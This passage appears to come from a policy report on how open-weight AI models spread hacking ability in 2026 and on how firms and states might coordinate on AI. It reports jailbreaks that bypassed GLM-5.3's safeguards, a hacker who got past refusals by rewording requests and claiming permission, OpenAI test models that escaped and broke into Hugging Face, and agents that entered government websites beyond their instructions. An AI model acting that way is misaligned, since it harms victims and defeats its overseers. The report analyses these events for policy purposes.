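AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there did not prove that a model could break into a well-run bank. The researchers tested models on fewer networks than short tasks, so the seven-month figure is less certain than the four-month one. They did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. They also warned that the results did not show whether open models would soon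 match the jump Mythos Preview had made.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, shortly before its weights were due out at the end of July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. At that point, an open model could attack a small, badly defended company by itself once given a way in, but it still lacked the skill that had alarmed people in April.

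### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but did not publish the weights, saying that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company needed two more weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that a few security partners could use it in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before. The weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The release date matters more for access than the announcement date because Z.ai could still have withheld the weights until then.

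By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. Baptista and Chen report that the company built both on the same base model and trained the new one on longer and more varied tasks. This is a problem for efforts to control dangerous abilities by tracking how many chips developers have, because the improvement came from more training rather than a bigger model.

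The delay gave Z.ai's partners a fortnight to search their own code, but it did much less to make the published model safe. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers tested the model in September, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers also made an altered copy that refused fewer requests and still did most ordinary work, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Z.ai had said it would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but a company can enforce such a rule only on its own service.

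In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 fully succeeded on none. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, but the American government, in an assessment published 12 days earlier, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far.

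Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview therefore limited access for a little under five months before anyone could download a comparable model, at least for this kind of work. KIberblick says GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. But anyone can rent the model from a hosting company, and the hardware needed for this level of ability will probably shrink. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best available within a year. If that holds for hacking, gaming computers could be running models in 2027 with an ability that only Anthropic's partners had in April 2026.

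### Why the measured gap depends on the task

Two estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models, published within a month of each other, disagree. The American government puts the gap at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a larger gap using Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests.

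| Source | Open model | What was tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 |
| The Straits Times, on the American government's September assessment | GLM-5.3 | Hacking tasks | About 4 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Combined index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement arises because testers set different tasks. In Z.ai's own comparison with Anthropic's Mythos 5, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at confirming flaws in code (84.5 per cent against 83.8), which on its own would suggest that the gap had closed. But it was far behind at building exploits (54.4 against 78.0), and in a six-hour test it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247.

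The gap between open and closed models is even wider on longer tasks. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular tested the open model Kimi K3 on three sets of problems. The model did well on self-contained technical tasks. It was also the first open model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. When it had to find new flaws in real software and prove that they mattered, it made progress but completed none of the tasks. Irregular thinks that open models know enough about security and mainly lack the reliability to continue a long operation after setbacks. GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different test.

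Measuring open models' lag in months can mislead after a sudden jump, because it shows how long they took to match an earlier closed model but gives little indication of how far closed models have advanced since. In June, GLM-5.2 was four months behind by this measure, because it matched a model from February. Yet it scored less than half as much on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, which was only two months old.

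Public tests may also overstate the ability of open models. *how far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the general gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers may train towards tests they can see. CAISI found something similar with GLM-5.2, which did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that the centre had written itself.

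A water company with old software needs to know when a freely available model becomes good enough to break in, which can happen while that model is still a year behind the best one. For defenders, the distance to the best model is therefore often the wrong thing to measure, which is Toner's point about fixed capabilities. That distance does help to predict how long the adaptation buffer will last once a closed model has shown that something is possible. Based on evidence from 2026, the buffer for hacking is roughly four to seven months.

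### What attackers did with it

The best-documented case of harm predates GLM-5.3 and involves closed models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was not very skilled. He edited his CV on the computer he used for the attacks, which revealed to investigators his full name and that he lived in Addis Ababa. He gave the models vague instructions and let them work out most of the technical detail. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and stressed that he had permission.

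Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is an "unwinnable battle", since an open model could now do the same work, and that governments should put their effort into better security. His case against restricting access is strong for ordinary break-ins. But he also observes that a criminal's request can be distinguished from an honest one only by knowing about the user. This supports vetting users, at least for abilities that open models do not yet have.

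In late October, so many critical flaws came to light at once that the month became known as "Black October". They included one called PHP2Shell and others in the programming platform GitLab. Lambert cites reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions, though he points out that such thefts were common long before AI.

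Lambert gives no evidence that criminals using GLM-5.3 caused the wave of disclosures. A disclosure means someone has reported a flaw, usually the first step towards repairing it, and defenders with Mythos or OpenAI's models were looking for flaws harder than ever. Google's rising count of exploited flaws covered only the months up to August, so it cannot show the effect of the open release either. The Associated Press reported no evidence that a cyberattack caused the November outages at large companies and American government agencies.

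Chmura's forecast looks roughly right, and Wiblin's has not come true. By early December, attackers were exploiting more flaws and defenders were stretched, but no one had shown that AI-assisted hackers had brought down a country's hospitals or power supply.

### When a repair gives the flaw away

The clearest evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do for a criminal comes from an experiment. Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix some time before it reaches users, and the fix can reveal the flaw. Attackers have always been able to exploit this delay, known as the patch gap, but doing so used to take skill and a lot of time.

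*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page would have been enough to expose the files on a person's computer. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, although the researchers described it only as a security exercise.

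The researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and trials, so an ordinary criminal starting from scratch could not have done this for $1,000. They spent about the same amount again on Chrome and failed. That failure does not reassure them much, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. On the most recent Firefox versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

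Lambert also points out that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and then profit from what he stole.

The experiment complicates the case for giving defenders early access. Mozilla was a major success of that approach, yet its browser was still open to attack six times in a row. Each repair protects users once they install it, but until then it helps attackers. The more flaws defenders find, the more often this happens. Ament and colleagues therefore want developers to keep repairs private until release and to release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, which may be too slow when a model can build an attack in under two days.

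### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview frightening, so the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. There would have been more break-ins, but he expected existing trends to speed up rather than danger to jump suddenly. He thought the people who had warned of disaster had made a testable prediction and would soon be proved wrong.

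Black October followed. By the 30th, Lambert still largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it, and stressed that he was no expert on security. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software, at great expense. He expected technology companies to have to work extra hard, but he did not expect public infrastructure to fail.

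The best reply to him is that people had been preparing for 143 days when GLM-5.3 came out. By then, Fasano and colleagues write, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and security agencies had told everyone to get ready. An open release in April would have given criminals the same tool on the first day, before the people who could repair those flaws knew about any of them. The calm in September may therefore be a result of the restriction, so it is weak evidence that the restriction was unnecessary.

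The strength of this reply depends on how many of the flaws people had repaired. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had repaired very few, which supports Lambert. If most of the flaws were still there in September and criminals had a tool to find them, something other than the repairs was holding the criminals back. Perhaps they had not yet learned to use the tool, or were making enough money by older methods. But large companies had repaired much more, and they run the systems whose failure would have hurt the most people. A month is also a short time for criminals to change their habits. On balance, the autumn is good evidence against the claim that an open model of this kind causes collapse within weeks, but much weaker evidence about what an April release would have done.

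Lambert also thinks that open models help to balance attack and defence. One example is from July, when OpenAI's escaped test models broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, believes the same systems could fend off millions more attacks. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated, because an extortion gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about the organisations they have in mind, since Hugging Face has many staff who can put an open model to work the same day.

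### Taking the hacking out of the model

Moonshot tried to limit what its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, learned about hacking during training. The company found hacking material in both the texts the model studied midway through training and the exercises it practised on later. It removed this material and kept the general programming, as The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains.

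On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, a version trained without these precautions scored 90.5 per cent and the release version scored 81.0, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. That is a real reduction in ability, and removing safeguards afterwards would not undo it. But a tool that succeeds four times in five is still useful to an attacker, who can usually try again after a failure. The new model also beat its predecessor, so a criminal who switched to it would have gained. Ament and colleagues thought it might even be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they had tested.

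The result fits Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill at programming and reasoning. A company could presumably go further by making the model worse at programming, but then few people would want to use it.

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that rule, an open model may do anything the best model can already do, even if only vetted users have access to that model. If every developer of open models followed the rule, dangerous abilities would still spread, but a few months later. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese government had proposed stricter rules a week earlier, which would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict exports of tools that find flaws.

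### Why biology may go differently

AISI says its results apply only to hacking, so the experience of 2026 does not show that the world can cope with open models whatever they can do. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for biology, where safeguards may be weaker still. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

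We can also learn more about the risk of hacking from a quiet autumn than we could about the risk of biological attacks from a quiet decade. Thousands of criminals attack computers every day, so if a new model helped them a great deal, someone would probably notice within months. But very few people try to start epidemics. Suppose that an open model raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack from one in 1,000 to one in 100. There would still be a 90 per cent chance of no such attack in the following ten years. Lambert's argument from the lack of visible change would seem stronger each year, even though the risk would still be ten times higher than before the model's release.

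His confidence that people will muddle through also depends on their getting many chances, as Mozilla did. A delay of four to seven months was useful for browsers but might achieve very little against a virus, because biological defences take years to build.

However, making a disease still takes materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Filtering the training data may also work better than it did for Moonshot, because a model could do almost everything its users want without knowing how to handle a dangerous virus.

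## Whether companies and states can agree to develop and release AI together

Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks, and Moonshot took hacking material out of its training data. Each company set its own terms and could have dropped them the next day. But an agreement between rivals needs a limit that they all understand in the same way, such as a level of ability that nobody passes without certain safeguards. It also needs a way for them to check on one another and consequences for breaking the limit. Each party needs a reason to join, since no one can make a sovereign state sign.

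By December 2026 there were many proposals for such agreements and several voluntary pauses, but few binding rules.

### How checking changes the choice

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets only 1 because of the danger. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
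|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back.

Now suppose that both developers have promised to hold back, and that monitors catch cheating half the time, early enough for the other developer to start racing too. When one is caught, both get 1, but a penalty of 1 reduces the cheater's payoff to 0. Cheating now yields 4 if undetected and 0 if caught, an average of 2. The developer that kept its promise gets 0 if the cheating is undetected and 1 if it is caught, an average of 0.5.

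| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. More generally, if monitors catch a cheat in time with probability d and the penalty is F, cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + d(1 − F). That is less than 3 when

d > 1/(3 + F).

Monitors have to catch more than one cheat in four if the penalty is 1, and more than one in three if there is no penalty. The penalty makes little difference because the rival's return to racing is already a punishment. How quickly monitors catch a cheat matters much more, since catching one that has already won does no good.

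Monitoring doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. But it reduces how much the two need to trust each other. In the second table, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. If monitors caught nine cheats in ten, that threshold would fall to one in 27. In the first table, no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice.

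These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 4, the value of winning alone. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, each of which would change that value. Under the "dominance doctrine", whoever builds superintelligence first can overpower everyone else. If winning alone is then worth 100 instead of 4, monitors have to catch more than 97 cheats in 100. Under the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of superintelligence no matter who builds it, so cheating gains nothing and a government might hold back even without monitors. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over a great deal of human work but nobody conquers the world with it. A lead is then worth a lot of money, and ordinary inspections and fines might be enough. Governments that disagree about what superintelligence would do will therefore disagree about how strict an agreement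 has to be.

### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest thing to check because only a few factories make the most advanced ones, and the data centres that hold them usually need a lot of electricity and are large enough for satellites to photograph.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because from outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. The difference has shrunk as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Much of that work is producing answers, as in ordinary use.

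In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how developers train AI models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to see whether the record and the snapshots matched. But this works only if nobody has tampered with the chips and the inspectors know about every large cluster.

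Chip inspections can't detect a better training method or a stolen copy of a model's weights on a hard drive. They may also miss large gains from modest extra training, such as GLM-5.3's.

An evaluator who works inside a company and talks to its engineers every day might hear about a secret training run that would never show up on an electricity bill. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic as its employees have, including desks, badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes him as saying that the evaluators would verify the company's safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*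 (2026)). This could work well among American companies, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing giving the other's inspectors such access to its most important laboratory.

### What arms inspectors found and missed

The international body that Russell wanted in 1945 nearly became official policy a year later. In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international authority take over the world's dangerous nuclear plants, and offered to give up its own bombs afterward. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first. Neither country would act before the other, and the plan failed.

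Later treaties did better by limiting things that each side could count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could photograph, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, they destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But good evidence of cheating doesn't force a country to stop. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile and Russia denied it.

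Inspectors can miss a programme altogether, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting. Governments then drew up rules that give inspectors wider access, but each country can choose whether to accept them.

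The ban on biological weapons was less successful. The 1972 convention prohibits them completely but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and officials did not admit the truth until 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without reliably catching violators.

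Inspectors can count AI chips in a data centre, much as they counted missiles. AI research is harder to inspect, as biology is, because the same people and equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work. An agreement that limits computing power would therefore be easier to check than one that limits what developers may discover or what their models can do, though the second kind would more directly address what people fear.

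### Pausing without an agreement

OpenAI slowed down more than once in 2026 without any agreement. After its test models broke into Hugging Face in July, it changed how it trains and monitors its most capable systems. It paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Much of the work on its Astra models had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, and the company moved safety research first.

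In September, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. It then paused training of its most advanced models. A week later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)).

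OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. OpenAI trains its leading models without live internet access, and has other strong models try to break out of the system that contains them. The company admits that the new requirements slow its releases. It wrote the requirements, decides whether a model meets them, and can change them at will.

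Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said this was a precaution that no incident had prompted, and that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by then (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). Open models are only four to seven months behind in hacking, so a six-week delay could use up between a fifth and a third of that lead.

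These pauses are good evidence that leading companies will give up some speed for safety even when nobody forces them to. But each pause lasted only weeks, and the two companies did not coordinate them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI described its pause as costly and complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

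Both companies had already allowed for rivals that refuse to stop. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. "High" abilities could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and require safeguards before release. "Critical" abilities could open new routes, and require safeguards during development as well. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections, provided that this doesn't raise the overall risk.

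Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company explained the decision by pointing to what would happen if one developer paused and others didn't.

It makes sense for a company acting alone to reserve the right to relax its standards when a rival does, because in both tables the worst result is to hold back while a rival races. But if every company does this, the least careful of them can lower the standard for all. A promise to pause whenever the others do would be much more useful, if the companies could check that the others had paused.

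### A limit for every company

Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators and for American companies to agree on safety standards and on how fast to proceed. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who jointly slow down can look like a cartel, so he asked the government to consider waivers. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones so that Chinese companies wouldn't speed up while American ones slowed down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should slow down, but Donald Trump dismissed the idea two days later and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

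In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would require risk assessments before companies train a model or use it internally, and independent tests that could lead the government to block it. Evaluators would work inside each company. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one, and they could not keep making models more capable unless they also improved their safeguards.

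Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. But InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would accept a wait four to six times as long if his competitors had to accept it too, which is roughly what the payoff tables predict. Amodei welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, but argued that a single company could put the public in danger by backing out.

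OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, which appeared hours after Amodei's, would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before a model crossed each agreed threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, the developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

It is hard to find a threshold that means the same thing in every laboratory. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders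 also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). A limit based on perplexity alone might also have missed GLM-5.3's gains from extra training.

Enforcement is also missing. OpenAI left open who would impose the limits and what part governments would play. In September it had proposed international technical standards that each country could write into its own laws or ignore, and said they were not meant as a system of licences or compulsory approval (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026)). Common measurements would still be useful, since nobody can enforce a limit that each company measures differently, but on their own they don't provide an independent check or a penalty.

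### From promises to law

A national law can supply both, and companies must comply whether or not they have a reason to join. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups argued that when openness is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

Congress had passed no such law by early December, but it had three serious proposals before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

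| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, possible limits on how fast abilities grow, and liability for unintended harm to others |

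The MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would turn the Trump administration's current practice into a permanent rule. But the Act would not cover models that developers use only internally, so it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use. It would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require companies to keep the growth of their models' abilities within set bounds and to maintain human oversight. These requirements could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

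Its great weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole race lasts in Gan's model. An exception is that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

The FRONTIER Act has also changed substantially since July. Its first version had sponsors from both parties and would have let the government suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It was part of a larger package that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The revised version leaves state laws alone but no longer has a Republican sponsor, while the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

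The companies' support for regulation also has limits. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. Amodei's November principles are stricter than that draft. Critics still find them too mild, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

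California, New York and Illinois already have binding safety laws for the most advanced models. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, and losing its European customers might cost it much more. These powers cover American companies, and no comparable federal law gives them to an American regulator. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could intervene in a training run like the ones OpenAI paused.

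### Washington and Beijing

American and European laws do not bind a Chinese company that sells nothing in either place, and Chinese law does not bind American or European companies that sell nothing in China. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would count as serious or what each side would tell the other. *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* (UA.News) reports that the two governments also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

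After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major.

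The agreement sets out a shared aim but no precise limit, inspections or penalty. It could still be valuable, because a working telephone line and a habit of asking a person first would make an accidental war like the one in Critch's story less likely. Both sides have an obvious interest in avoiding such a war. Neither measure would slow the development of AI. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for supremacy, and Trump said in Shenzhen that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

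Four days before Bessent spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Amodei wants even stricter limits. He thinks a bigger lead would let American companies be more careful, and the 2013 race model supports this view, since a leader with a larger advantage can take more precautions.

However, Roussel and colleagues found that a weaker state may race because it sees no other chance of winning. China has also ordered few of the American chips it can still buy, according to Bessent, because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If it succeeds, foreign inspectors will find its chips harder to count than if most of them had come from factories outside China. Export controls may therefore gain time now but make a later agreement harder to verify.

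Britain hopes to bring more countries in. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a sensible forum because China and the United States both belong to it. But the Compact is only a proposal, and any agreement that both governments would sign quickly would probably require little of them.

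Treaties on AI are generally hard to make quickly enough. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that leading AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states and international organizations can design rules. They therefore treat companies' decisions about whether and how to release a model as part of arms control.

### A worldwide halt

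In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence until someone could show that it was safe to continue. MIRI, a Californian organization, expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and research into better methods. People could keep using existing AI for ordinary purposes.

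The draft would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth perhaps half a million dollars at the time, to sites that inspectors could monitor. Both thresholds are far stricter than anything in the American bills.

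The limit on research is the most intrusive part, and the plan would not last without it. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year. After three years, a developer could do with 10²⁴ calculations what used to take 27 times as many, which is more than it took to train GPT-4. Governments would therefore have to keep tightening a limit on training alone, as in Toner's uranium example. If researchers stopped finding better methods, the same limit could work for much longer. But governments would then have to find out what researchers were working on, and the Soviet biological programme shows how badly such monitoring can fail.

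Of these proposals, only MIRI's draft tries to meet all the requirements of an agreement between rival states in detail. MIRI concedes that the political will for it doesn't exist and that further advances could make it less effective. The weakest part is the reason to join, because a government has to believe something close to the extinction doctrine before it will give up the prospect of superintelligence, and the present American government plainly doesn't.

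### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses can restrain governments that see AI as a route to military dominance, but they expect the threat of sabotage by rivals to do so. If one state rushed to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the system or use it against them. They would want to stop the project, and could do so by secretly sabotaging its training runs or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. Every leading state knows this, so none should try.

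They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to damage. In the payoff tables, sabotage would work like a penalty that needs no court or treaty. Russell reached a similar conclusion about the atomic bomb a few years after his speech in the Lords, when he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control.

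Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would have to work to keep the stand-off peaceful. States would have to tell one another in advance which actions would provoke which responses, so that a small act of sabotage didn't lead to war. They should also build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to know that nobody is rushing to build superintelligence.

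Critics have concentrated on that last condition. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states would find it much harder to follow each other's progress than the theory assumes. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a step towards superintelligence might be a better training method tested by a few engineers. A state that misses such a step will act too late, while one that is too suspicious may attack a harmless project. If the chance of such a mistake were 5 per cent each year, the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 40 per cent.

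The threat may also be hard to believe. Bombing another nuclear power's data centre could start the war the arrangement is meant to prevent, so a determined government might bet that its rival wouldn't dare. Secret sabotage is less risky, but it only delays a developer that has copies of its work. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to bury, scatter or hide its data centres, which would make its rivals more nervous.

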